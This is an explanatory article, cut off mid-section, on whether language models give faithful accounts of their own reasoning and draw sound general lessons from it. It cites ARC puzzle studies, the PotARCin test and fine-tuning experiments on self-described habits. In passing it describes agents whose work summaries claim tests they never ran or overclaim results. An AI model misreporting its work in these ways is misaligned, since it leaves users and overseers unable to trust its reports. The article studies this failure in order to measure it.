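# Whether AI models can summarise their own reasoning and draw reliable general lessons from it

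## What a self-summary and a general lesson are, and how each can be wrong

A large language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly estimating which word or fragment of a word should come next. People who use these models for mathematics, programming or research often ask how the model reached its result and what they should remember for the next problem of the same kind. The replies are fluent and usually sound sensible, but a correct result doesn't show that they are true, so they need separate tests.

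A self-report is anything a model states about its own reasoning, actions, habits or confidence. A self-summary is a self-report that condenses the model's reasoning or work, and it is wrong if it misdescribes what the model did. A general lesson is a claim that the model draws from cases it has solved and presents as true of cases it has not yet seen. Even a lesson that accurately describes the past work can be wrong, because new cases may differ from the ones the model solved.

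### What the model writes and what the user reads

Many current models write a working text before they answer, in which they try steps, check them and sometimes change course. This text is called the chain of thought, and a language model trained to write a long one is called a reasoning model. Users often cannot read the chain of thought, though they may get a shortened version, called a reasoning summary. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* describes the chain of thought of o3 and o4-mini, two models from 2025, as internal, and users can see only a summary. At Anthropic, according to its *extended thinking* documentation, a different model writes the summary, and the model that did the thinking never receives it. Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking* explains that one newer Claude model returns no thinking by default and a summary only on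 request. Researchers who want the full text can use gpt-oss, a model that OpenAI lets others run themselves, but OpenAI's hosted models do not offer the full text, according to its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*.

A second system writes reasoning summaries of Anthropic's type, so they are not strictly self-reports. That system can misstate a chain of thought that was itself sound.

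The explanation in the final answer is a separate text from the chain of thought. *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* (2025), a study of inconsistency in reasoning models, used another model as a judge and instructed it to look for cases where a model guesses in its chain of thought but presents the answer as the product of careful reasoning. The judge marks each pair of texts as consistent or inconsistent. A "consistent" verdict means only that the two texts agree and does not show whether either matches the model's underlying computation.

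Some models also act as agents. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that perform actions, observe the effects, and use the feedback to adapt what they do next. An agent is built from a language model and a harness, the code that builds the model's prompts, calls tools such as a browser or a command line, and loops through the steps without a person guiding each one. Because tool calls pass through the harness, it can log them and their results. This log, the action record, shows which commands ran but not why the model chose them.

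Suppose an agent has spent an hour on a slow website and the site is now faster. Its user might ask for any of five things:

- Its reasons: why did it change the database settings? The reply is wrong if something else produced that choice.
- A summary of its work. The user can compare this with the action record and may find a test in the summary that the agent never ran, or an overclaim, which is a statement that the model's own evidence does not support ("the site is now fast everywhere", after one measurement).
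- The rule it used to decide which pages to work on. A rule covers many decisions at once, so the user can try it on a decision the agent has yet to make.
- A lesson for later cases. This is true or false of other websites, whatever happened on this one.
- Its confidence, usually a percentage, which a single case can hardly refute.

In practice, summaries and lessons are mixed together. "I found the slowest query and fixed it; always start with the slowest query" contains a brief summary and a lesson, and hints at a rule. Any of the three could be false while the others are true.

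### Accuracy, faithfulness and calibration

A lesson is accurate if it is true of the task, including unseen cases. A self-report is faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence should be true.

Faithfulness is easy to confuse with other properties. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) uses a definition by the researcher Camburu that also distinguishes an account of how the model decided from a sound argument for the right answer.

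A small puzzle shows how one of these properties can hold without another. A model is given two examples, in which 0 gives 0 and 2 gives 4, and has to find the rule. Doubling and squaring both fit. The two rules agree only where x² = 2x, or x(x − 2) = 0, which means only on 0 and 2. For 3, doubling gives 6 and squaring gives 9. Suppose that the true rule is doubling, and that the examiner tests the model only on 0 and 2.

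| Rule the model uses | Rule the model states | True of the task? | True of the model's process? | Score on 0 and 2 | Its answer for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double | Double | Yes | Yes | 100% | 6, correct |
| Square | Double | Yes | No | 100% | 9, wrong |
| Square | Square | No | Yes | 100% | 9, wrong |
| Double | Square | No | No | 100% | 6, correct |

The examiner sees four perfect scores. A model that squares but reports "double" gives a good lesson, since anyone who follows it will get 3 right, although the model itself gets it wrong. The report helps a reader who wants advice but misleads one who wants to predict the model. A model that squares and reports "square" has the task wrong, but its report is faithful. For a developer, this is probably the more useful failure because the report exposes the mistake. The oddest case is the model that doubles but reports "square", because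 it keeps answering correctly and its next answer contradicts the rule it reported.

The model may also have memorised the two pairs without using any rule. In that case, "double it" is still a correct rule for the task, but any claim by the model to have followed a rule is false.

Asking about 3 helps a great deal, but the answer shows only what the model does with 3, and the examiner has to assume that it did the same with 0 and 2. No list of answers could show whether a model doubles a number or adds it to itself, because these two different procedures always give the same answer. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many existing tests of faithfulness rest on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Doubling and squaring are a counterexample on the short test of 0 and 2, and doubling a number and adding it to itself are a counterexample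 on every test. Answers are therefore better evidence that a stated rule is false of a model than that it is true.

No one can observe the reasoning process directly, so researchers measure faithfulness through proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that these proxies rest on different assumptions, may capture different aspects of faithfulness, and can lead to different conclusions across tasks and models. At a minimum, a faithfulness check must be able to fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recalls that some explanation methods gave the same output after researchers had replaced the model's internal numbers with random ones, so the output could not have explained anything about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that anyone will find a strictly faithful explanation of a complex model, and they call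 for judging faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no.

Calibration adds a further way to go wrong. After seeing 0 and 2, a model can be certain of its answers for 0 and 2, but it has no business being certain of the rule. If it states "double" with 95% confidence in a hundred puzzles like this one and is right in fifty, it is badly calibrated, however good its answers on the cases it has seen. A model that said 50% would be well calibrated, and could still be wrong about which rule it had itself applied. (There are several ways to turn calibration into a single score.)

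### Why a correct answer may come with a wrong account

There are three reasons to expect problems, all of them still hypotheses. Each predicts a kind of failure that experiments can look for, and any of them might matter less in practice than in theory.

Several rules can fit the same cases. If 2 gives 4, the rule could be doubling or squaring. Learning that 3 gives 6 rules out squaring, but not "double it, unless the number is above 100". If this is a main source of error, lessons should fail most often when a model draws them from few cases or from cases that closely resemble each other, and more varied cases should help. Agents seem especially prone to this error, since an agent that has sped up one website has one success and dozens of changes that might explain it.

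When someone asks a model how it reached an answer, the model also has to generate new text that fits the question, because it does not replay the computation. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) makes the strongest version of this claim, that the model returns statistically probable text without access to the causes it purports to describe. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Comșa and Shanahan report an example from an older model. In late 2024, they asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The description listed brainstorming, imagery and revision, and said that the model had read the poem aloud several times, which it has no means of doing. Human writers do say such things, and the training data contain many of their accounts.

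But "without access" seems too strong as a general claim, because a model can reread its own chain of thought as long as that text is still in its input. OpenAI describes a set-up for multi-step conversations in which the system discards the chain of thought after each turn. If a user asks one turn later how the model worked something out, the model has to answer without that text.

Comșa and Shanahan also give an example of an accurate self-report. It concerns sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choice is and that the model cannot access directly. At a low setting, Gemini Pro 1.0 correctly estimated that its temperature was relatively low, citing the consistency of its replies. The same prompt at a high setting did not produce an accurate report. Comșa and Shanahan count such a correct estimate as minimal introspection, because the setting affects the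 text the model writes, and that text affects the report. An account generated as fresh text can therefore be true, but is not guaranteed to be.

Finally, training usually rewards the answer and how well the account reads. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that current training pushes language models towards plausible explanations at the expense of faithful ones. Human ratings may not correct this, because people can judge only whether an explanation convinces them. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people cannot judge whether it is faithful, since they would not need an explanation if they already understood the model.

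A self-summary can be useful without being true. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imaginary system that highlights the words it supposedly relied on. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would do better with these highlights because they could spot the wrong answers by the highlighted punctuation, but the highlights would still misdescribe how the system decides. If training does produce accounts that are useful but false, rewarding correct answers more heavily should do little to make the accounts truthful, and developers would have to reward truthful accounts directly.

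### The comparison with people

Psychologists found a version of this problem in people long before language models existed. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 passers-by at a store judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, yet no one mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly, virtually everyone denied that it had affected their choice. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people in such situations judge what would be a plausible cause, using theories they largely share with others, rather than remembering how they decided. On this account, people didn't mention position because, unlike knit or sheerness, it doesn't sound like a reason to like stockings.

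Psychologists call a false answer of this kind confabulation, and *Stranger than Fiction* quotes a definition under which the speaker does not intend to deceive.

A less famous experiment in the same article as the stockings study is more useful for thinking about models. Participants read a job applicant's file in which the experimenters had varied five details, such as whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. They rated her on four qualities and then reported how each detail had affected their ratings. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed what effect such details would have. The participants' reports and the outsiders' guesses correlated at between 0.77 and 0.99. For ratings of intelligence, both closely matched the real effects (correlations of 0.94 for participants and 0.98 for outsiders). For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the participants' reports had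 little or no positive relation to the real effects (−0.31, 0.14 and 0.11).

Given this evidence, even a correct report may come from common knowledge. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed using the word "awareness" only when a person's report is more accurate than that of an observer who has a general description of the situation. The corresponding term for models is privileged access, which means information a model has about itself that an outside observer of its behaviour lacks.

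Researchers still disagree about how far this pessimism extends. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and they granted that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study tests whether people know the causes of a decision process, when the proper target of introspection is the process itself. Newer experiments also give a more favourable picture of human self-knowledge. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes or between films, each described by nine attributes, and then report how much weight they had given to each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the weights that best explained the choices at 0.80 and 0.86 on average in two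 studies of homes, and at 0.57 for films. Observers who saw the same choices and were paid for accuracy did worse. Participants were less good at naming their overall method of choosing. Between 35% and 47% got it fully right, compared with about 17% expected by chance.

These findings show that fluent and sincere reasons can be false, and that whether they are may depend heavily on the type of decision, but they are not evidence about language models. A model could explain itself less accurately than people do, since it has learned from human explanations and can reproduce them without a similar process behind them. But a model is much easier to test, because an experimenter can rerun it with one detail changed as often as the budget allows.

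The comparison with outside observers does apply to models, and it is a demanding test. Gemini's correct estimate that its temperature was low meets Comșa and Shanahan's definition of introspection, but it gives no sign of privileged access, because someone who had read its steady, predictable replies could have guessed the same. Even a model that outperformed its observers might have made better inferences, a possibility that *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* calls difficult to rule out completely in people.

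## Puzzle experiments that score the stated rule apart from the answer

In the doubling puzzle, an examiner who saw only the answers for 0 and 2 could not tell which rule a model had used. Some researchers therefore ask the model to state the rule, in words or as a program. They choose the rule themselves, show the model a few examples of it in the prompt, and usually ask for the answer to a new case as well. Because they know the rule, they can mark the answer and the stated rule separately.

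If a model gives the right answer but states the wrong rule, its general lesson would mislead anyone who relied on it. A wrong answer alongside the right rule suggests that the model misapplied the rule. Comparing the stated rule with the known one measures its accuracy, but is weaker evidence of faithfulness. The main evidence of faithfulness is whether the stated rule matches the model's own answer.

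### What a grid puzzle looks like

Many of these experiments use puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet introduced in 2019, or puzzles modelled on them. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured "before" and "after" grids. The solver then gets a new "before" grid and has to produce the "after" grid, cell by cell. Grids range from a single cell to 30 by 30 cells, in up to ten colours. *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (Ahn, Do and colleagues, 2026) describes an easy puzzle in which the solver draws a blue outline around the grey tiles. In a harder one, every group of fewer than three connected tiles of the same colour turns green.

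People are good at these puzzles. Ahn and colleagues gave 75 of them to 260 participants, with up to three attempts at each, and average accuracy was about 90% in a small supervised experiment and 80% in a larger online one. Participants often gave similar wrong answers, so they probably reached many of them by following the same mistaken rule.

Language models usually receive the grids as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour. The digits are arbitrary labels, but a model can detect that one is larger than another or that one is even, which a person looking at the coloured picture can't do.

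### The ConceptARC study

ConceptARC is a set of 480 puzzles, designed to be easy for people, about 16 simple concepts such as inside and outside. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested three reasoning models from 2025 on these puzzles: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The models saw the puzzles as text in some runs and as images in others, with or without the ability to run Python code. Each reply had to contain a rule and an output grid. The human data came from an earlier study, in which people saw the puzzles as images, drew the output grid and wrote down their rule.

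The researchers read the rules and sorted them into three classes:

- A *correct-intended* rule fits the examples and uses the concept that the designers had in mind.
- A *correct-unintended* rule also fits the examples, but by some other route.
- An *incorrect* rule fails on the examples.

One team member classified each rule, another reviewed the classification, and the team discussed disagreements. The table gives the results for puzzles in text form, with Python available. The last four columns cover only the puzzles where the output grid was right.

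| Solver | Output grids right | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Not classifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People (images) | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

o3 did slightly better than people on the grids alone, but about 27% of its correct grids came with a rule that was unintended or wrong. The figure for people was 7%, or 9% excluding the rules that nobody could classify.

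Among the rules that fitted the examples, regardless of the output grid, about 30% were unintended when the models read text and 27% when they saw images. The share depended heavily on the concept, and was 71% in text for puzzles about which shape lies on top of or underneath another, where few of the stated rules mentioned depth.

These rates, measured across many puzzles, are much more stable than a model's rule for any one puzzle. When Beger and colleagues ran 48 of the test cases three times, the overall rates barely changed, but a model's rule fell into the same class all three times in only 54% to 56% of cases.

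### A right grid from an unintended rule

In one ConceptARC puzzle, the input is a row of coloured cells and the output is a single cell in the colour of the middle one. A human participant stated this rule, and o3 stated it in more technical language. Claude's rule was to find the digits that appear least often, sort them in ascending order and return the second smallest, or the only one if there is just one. This rule fitted all the examples and gave the right output for the test row. Gemini stated a very similar rule and also got the right output.

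Three invented rows show how the two rules can agree and then come apart:

| Row | Middle cell | Claude's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 4 9 | 4 | 4 (all three appear once, and 4 is the second smallest) |
| 3 3 6 8 8 | 6 | 6 (the only digit that appears once) |
| 4 1 9 | 1 | 4 (all three appear once, and 4 is the second smallest) |

The last row is the first row with two colours swapped. To a person it is the same puzzle, but someone who had learned Claude's lesson would get it wrong.

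Beger and colleagues tried something similar on a newer model, GPT-5.2, by replacing the ten digits with symbols such as "?" and "#". On the public ARC evaluation puzzles, its accuracy fell from 77% and 81% in two runs to 63% and 67%. The researchers call this experiment preliminary and interpret the drop as a sign of overfitting to the digits. Rows of punctuation may also be harder for a model to read, so we can't tell from the drop how many of the original answers depended on a rule about digits.

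Unintended rules don't have to involve digits. In a puzzle about stacked shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape as the one whose colour filled the smallest share of its bounding box. That rule worked on the examples and would have worked on the puzzle's other test grids, but it would fail on a similar puzzle where the bottom shape filled most of its bounding box.

### When the rule is right and the grid is wrong

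With images, unlike with text, the models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid. Even with Python, o3 produced only 29.2% of the grids correctly but stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles. The corresponding figures were 6.9% and 14.4% for Claude, and 5.8% and 23.5% for Gemini. Beger and colleagues attribute many of the failures to perception, since the models often misjudged the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place. Scoring only the grids would overrate these models' grasp of the rules in text and underrate it in images.

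Some grids were marked wrong because of their format rather than an error in reasoning. When Claude works without Python, counting these grids as correct raises its score on text puzzles from 60.2% to 72.5%.

In older models too, the ability to infer a rule did not always match the ability to apply it. *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (Qiu and colleagues, 2023) found that models could propose good rules and then misapply them to new cases. *MIRAGE* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) found that models could also answer new cases correctly without being able to state the rule. The ConceptARC results show that both patterns persisted in the reasoning models of 2025.

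A system can also pick up a rule without words. Deliège, Beger and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks*, studied an image model that stores a list of 512 adjustable numbers for each puzzle. They froze the rest of the model and adjusted only those numbers to fit a new puzzle's examples. A simple classifier could then tell from the numbers which of 15 known rules the puzzle followed, with 100% accuracy on a small artificial set of puzzles (chance was 6.7%). This model has no way of stating a rule, so a missing or poor statement is weak evidence that a system has failed to infer one.

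### Five more ways to use a rule

Mancoridis and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked models to define a concept and then use it, and found that models could define a concept correctly but still fail to use it. They argue that a test made for people shows that a model understands a concept only if models misunderstand it in the same ways people do. A model may misunderstand it in other ways, which the test was not designed to catch.

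Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, applied this idea to the 400 training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, the original version of ARC. The best models now solve most of these, and newer versions such as the interactive ARC-AGI-3 are meant to be harder. For each puzzle, the researchers added five tests of the same rule:

- **Definition:** write a Python program that carries out the rule. The researchers run it on the puzzle's own grids and on about 300 more.
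- **Classification:** say which of five new pairs of grids follow the rule. All five verdicts must be right.
- **Constrained generation:** invent a new pair that follows the rule.
- **Editing:** repair a pair that breaks the rule, while staying close to the original.
- **Inversion:** given an "after" grid, find a "before" grid that would produce it.

Definition is especially relevant because the program is a general lesson that a computer can check without anyone interpreting it. The researchers also wrote 50 new puzzles, since some of the models had probably trained on the public ones. The table shows the percentage of puzzles each model got right.

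| Model | Public: standard puzzle | Public: program | Public: all five tests | New: standard puzzle | New: program | New: all five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2 | 73.6 | 46.6 | 31 | 14 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1 | 79.2 | 58.2 | 45 | 12 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6 | 66.8 | 37.6 | 64 | 25 | 8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4 | 64.5 | 38.6 | 17 | 10 | 2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9 | 56.6 | 20.6 | 24 | 6 | 1 |

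On the public puzzles, the gap between solving the standard puzzle and passing all five tests ranges from 25 to 52 percentage points. Part of the gap comes from requiring five passes at once. A model that passed each test 80% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 33% of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Multiplying GPT-5.4's scores on the separate tests gives 34%, but it passed all five more often than that because a puzzle that is easy on one test tends to be easy on the others.

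To find out how much the variety of tests matters, Beger and colleagues retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed every test. Five different tests, run once each, exposed a failure 25.5% of the time, while a single test run five times exposed one 20.2% of the time. Varying the tests therefore exposed more failures, but on these puzzles repeating a single test would also have exposed most of the failures.

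The results for programs are more worrying. On the new puzzles, every model produced more correct grids than correct programs, and Gemini produced nearly four times as many. Coding mistakes explain little of this gap, since about 85% of the failed programs ran and returned a wrong grid. The comparison somewhat favours grids, because a program has to be right hundreds of times rather than once. But a lesson also has to hold across many cases if someone wants to reuse it.

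In the most extreme case that Beger and colleagues show, GPT-5.4 solved the standard version of puzzle 890034e9 but failed all five added tests, so its right answer was very weak evidence that it understood the rule. This is only one puzzle, however, and GPT-5.4's results vary a good deal between runs. It passed all five tests on 185 public puzzles in one run and 188 in the other, but only 146 puzzles were in both groups.

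To see whether models contradicted rules they had stated correctly, Beger and colleagues looked at cases where a model's program was right for the puzzle's own examples and test grid but the model's answer on another test was wrong. On the public puzzles, program and answer agreed in 21.1% of these cases. The researchers call this direct evidence of a Potemkin-like failure, but a low figure was almost guaranteed because a correct program will hardly ever agree with a wrong answer.

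The case counts in *PotARCin* imply that models with a correct program still failed on 7% of the classification verdicts, 16% of the invented pairs and 10% of the inversions. On the new puzzles, which had far fewer cases, the figures were 19%, 40% and 30%. Stating a rule correctly is therefore a good sign that a model can apply it to familiar puzzles, but a much weaker sign for unfamiliar ones.

Some of these errors probably reflect two different guesses at the rule rather than a contradiction, given how often the ConceptARC models changed their rule from run to run. Each test ran in a separate conversation, so the model could not see the program it had written and had to infer the rule again from the examples.

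### Rules hidden in game transcripts

Jin, Zhang and colleagues used games instead of grid puzzles in *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*. They showed models short transcripts of chess, poker, dice games and blackjack and asked for the rules behind them. Some rules were standard, and the researchers had invented the others. For example, a chess piece might move in a straight line and then shift one square diagonally, and in poker five consecutive prime numbers might beat three of a kind. In chess, a model saw 10 to 12 moves, with each piece moving at least three times. The models had no new case to answer, so only the stated rule was scored. GPT-4o compared each stated rule with the true rule three times, and the majority verdict counted.

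Most models got more than 90% of the standard rules right. On the invented rules, the reasoning models did worse than the ordinary ones. On one hidden chess rule, ordinary models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 55% to 65%, while the reasoning models scored below 25%.

Whether reasoning helps or harms rule-finding seems to depend on the model and the task. Two of the four reasoning models had only 32 billion parameters, far fewer than a model like DeepSeek-V3, although the full-size o3 also did badly. All eight models date from 2024 or early 2025, and later evidence from *PotARCin* suggests that reasoning can help. When Beger and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 without its thinking budget, its share of correct programs fell from 66.8% to 48.0%.

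Jin and colleagues also sorted the failed reasoning of three models, DeepSeek-R1, QwQ and Grok 3, by type of error, with two people reviewing each case. The table adds up their counts across the four games, though 82% of the cases come from chess.

| Error | What went wrong | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math overuse | Arithmetic on things that are not quantities, such as card suits | 2,223 | 50% |
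| Overgeneralisation | A rule drawn from a few examples and never checked | 1,027 | 23% |
| Hallucinated rule | A rule with no support in the transcript | 730 | 16% |
| Breakdown error | Attention to irrelevant features of the game | 249 | 6% |
| Summary error | Reasoning that stopped too early or went on too long | 217 | 5% |

The share of summary errors stays below 8% for every model in every game, but this does not show that models summarise their reasoning reliably. In this study, a "summary error" means that the model stopped reasoning at the wrong point. Nobody checked whether the final rule was a fair summary of the reasoning before it, so a model could misreport its own chain of thought without adding to this count.

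Overgeneralisation, which accounts for nearly a quarter of the failures, bears more directly on whether models can draw reliable general lessons. It may be partly fixable. Jin and colleagues gave the models a template with instructions to identify the relevant pieces or cards, propose a rule and then check it on further cases. Combined with worked examples and a limit of 1,000 tokens (word fragments), the template raised accuracy on several invented rules in chess and dice by 20% to 40%.

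### How much weight the scores can bear

One objection to these experiments is that the intended rule is not the only valid one. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) looked for short programs that reproduce the wrong grids that people and models gave on ARC puzzles. For 1.7% of the human errors they could reproduce, the program also got every example right, so those people had arguably made no mistake. On puzzles that both people and models got wrong, the figure was 3.0% for a weak model setting and 6.7% for Qwen3.5-27B, the most accurate model in the comparison. Counting every answer that differs from the official one as an error may therefore penalise the strongest solvers most.

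The ConceptARC researchers accept this point and do not call unintended rules incorrect. The human comparison has a related weakness, because people saw only pictures and had no digits to build a rule on. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might take the same shortcuts if they worked from the text, but nobody has tested this. Part of the difference between 27% and 7% could therefore come from the format.

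A lesson also needs some sense of how widely it applies. In one ARC puzzle, every grid is three cells wide, and the position of the grey cell in a row determines the row's new colour. One existing set of test grids extends this puzzle to grids nine cells wide by dividing each row into three regions, which nobody could have worked out from the examples. When Beger and colleagues ran the models' programs on this broader kind of test grid, accuracy fell to about 3%. That is weak evidence about the models, because a person would have failed too. Claude's rule for the middle cell is better evidence, because it fails when someone merely recolours the row.

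Judges make mistakes as well. In the ConceptARC study, four people independently classified 192 rules, and any two of them agreed 84.8% of the time on average. Errors at that rate could shift the 30% figure by several points, but they are unlikely to explain a threefold difference between o3 and people. The game study is more vulnerable to judging errors because GPT-4o was the only judge, and asking it three times does little to correct a mistake it makes consistently. Checking programs by running them avoids this problem, provided the researchers' reference program is right.

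The hardest objection is that a model may state one rule and use another. Beger and colleagues checked whether each stated rule described the output grid given with it, even when the grid was wrong, and found that it did in 92% to 98% of cases. They conclude that the rules are reasonable stand-ins for the models' reasoning. This rules out the crudest kind of false report, in which the rule has nothing to do with the answer. But the reply format put the rule first, so a model could have written the grid to match the rule, regardless of how it had arrived at that rule.

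Different rules can also produce the same grid. LeGris and colleagues tested their own method on 148 wrong grids they had made with known programs. The method found a program that reproduced the grid in almost every case, but it was the original program only about two-thirds of the time. A rule can therefore match a grid that a different process produced.

A better check would ask the model, in the same conversation, to solve new grids on which its stated rule and the rival rules give different answers. Neither ConceptARC nor *PotARCin* includes such a check. The row 4 1 9 would be enough to test Claude's rule for the middle cell. If Claude answered 4, it would be following its stated rule, but if it answered 1, its account of its own method would be in doubt.

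## Experiments that train a habit into a model and ask it to describe the habit

Researchers who give a model a grid puzzle know the puzzle's rule but not the rule the model used, so they can only loosely check whether the model's stated rule is the one it used. Other researchers choose the model's rule themselves. They fine-tune the model, continuing its training on a narrow set of examples until its behaviour changes. The examples show a habit, such as picking the riskier of two bets, without ever describing it. The researchers then confirm on new cases that the model has the habit, and ask it to describe what it does. Because they chose the habit and measured it, they can score the model's description against a known answer.

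When researchers ask a model to describe its habit, they must keep both the training examples and the model's own recent choices out of the prompt. A model that can see twenty risky bets can call them risky as any reader could, so its description would not be evidence of self-knowledge. Without those examples, a correct description must come from something training changed in the model or from a guess, and researchers need to rule out guessing separately.

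### An early failure with word rules

*Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) reported an early negative result. Its test, ArticulateRules, has a model label strings of five words True or False by a simple rule, such as whether the string contains the word "lizard". The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, a model from 2020, on ordinary strings and then on strings altered to include near misses, such as "parisian" where the rule requires "paris". For ten of the rules, the model then labelled more than 90% of new strings correctly, but when asked to state the rule in its own words, it got none of its 200 answers right.

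Making the task easier helped only a little. When the model had to choose between the true rule and a false one, it beat chance for about half of the ten rules. Sherburn and colleagues also trained it on correct statements of nine rules and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each rule. It still scored 0% on seven of the ten rules and above 15% on only one.

The prompts in these tests still contained 32 labelled strings. A person needs about 16 to work out even the hardest rule, so a careful reader could have found the rules from the examples alone, without any self-knowledge, but GPT-3 did not. For the three types of rule it followed best, GPT-4 correctly stated 72% of the rules without fine-tuning, compared with 7% for GPT-3. However, its prompt also contained examples, 64 of them, and it may have worked out the rules from those. Sherburn and colleagues accept that their method cannot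 distinguish a model that examines its own reasoning from one that writes the most likely next words.

GPT-3 also probably did not learn exactly the intended rules, so the researchers knew its actual rules only approximately. When they left one kind of altered string out of the training, the model's accuracy on that kind could fall below 90%. For changes in text formatting, it stayed above 90% for only three of the ten rules. This mismatch can hardly explain a score of zero, though, because the researchers also accepted any other rule that described the model's behaviour well.

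### Rules that a model pieces together during training

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, removed the examples from the prompt and got much better results. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on thousands of short documents, each giving one small clue to a hidden fact or rule. Then they asked the models directly about the fact or rule, which the models had never seen stated. The models had to answer without a chain of thought.

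| Task | What a training document shows | Question afterwards | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | The distance from "City 50337" to a known city | Which city is it? | Right 56% of the time |
| Functions | One input and output of a function with a random name | What does the function compute? | Right for most simple functions, poor on more complex ones |
| Parity | Whether a sum of hidden 0s and 1s is odd or even | Is this variable 0 or 1? | 80% probability on the right value |
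| Mixture | Inputs and outputs from one of two unnamed functions | Which two functions were they? | Poor, but better than the comparison score |
| Coins | One flip of a biased coin | How likely is heads? | Low accuracy, but sensitive to the bias |

In the coin task, each flip gave little evidence of the coin's bias. A model has to combine at least 122 flips to tell, with 90% confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. The models often gave the wrong figure. But for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models, Treutlein and colleagues could tell which coin the model had trained on from the probability it gave to "0.8".

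A model might answer "x + 14" to any question about a function, so Treutlein and colleagues also measured how often a model gave the same definition when they asked about a different function. As another control, they put up to 200 of the training documents in the prompt of a GPT-3.5 model that had not been trained on them. This model did worse than the fine-tuned models on all five tasks, and it essentially failed on locations, coins and parity. The fine-tuned models therefore probably worked out the rules during training, rather than recalling the examples when asked.

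These are general lessons, since a function's definition covers inputs that the model has never seen, and they show that a model can sometimes extract a true lesson from thousands of separate cases. They are weaker evidence that a model can report faithfully on itself. "City 50337 is Paris" is a fact about a city rather than about the model. Even for the functions, the researchers graded answers against their own definition, so a model that computed a function slightly wrongly but stated the right definition would still have been marked correct.

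### Risky choices and numerical preferences

In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues asked models about their own dispositions. In one experiment, described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), they trained models to make risk-seeking decisions and then asked how they would describe their predisposition when choosing between two lotteries. The models answered "Risk-seeking". In another experiment, described in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a model trained on examples of insecure code could state that the code it wrote was insecure. However, *Introspection Adapters* (2026) calls this ability unreliable in models that have not been trained to report on themselves.

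A model fine-tuned only to pick lotteries can come to call itself risk-seeking, possibly because it learned to associate such choices with that description before the fine-tuning. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, suggest that the original training text may already have linked unsafe code with people's reports of writing dangerous code.

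Later experiments by Wang and colleagues point to a simple mechanism. They instilled the risk-seeking habit using only a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal activity, and the model could still report the habit. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* takes this as a sign that an introspective mechanism is at least part of the explanation. But a single push towards "risky" might change both the model's choices and its self-description without the model examining anything. The report would still be true, because the same push would cause both the habit and the report. This would probably work best for broad habits with a common name. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) says that Wang and colleagues also found a weaker effect when the habit appears only after a particular trigger.

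Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested habits that no single push could produce. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo, and gave each one five random weights between −100 and +100 for features such as ceiling height and floor area. Each decision-maker picks the option with the higher weighted sum of features:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

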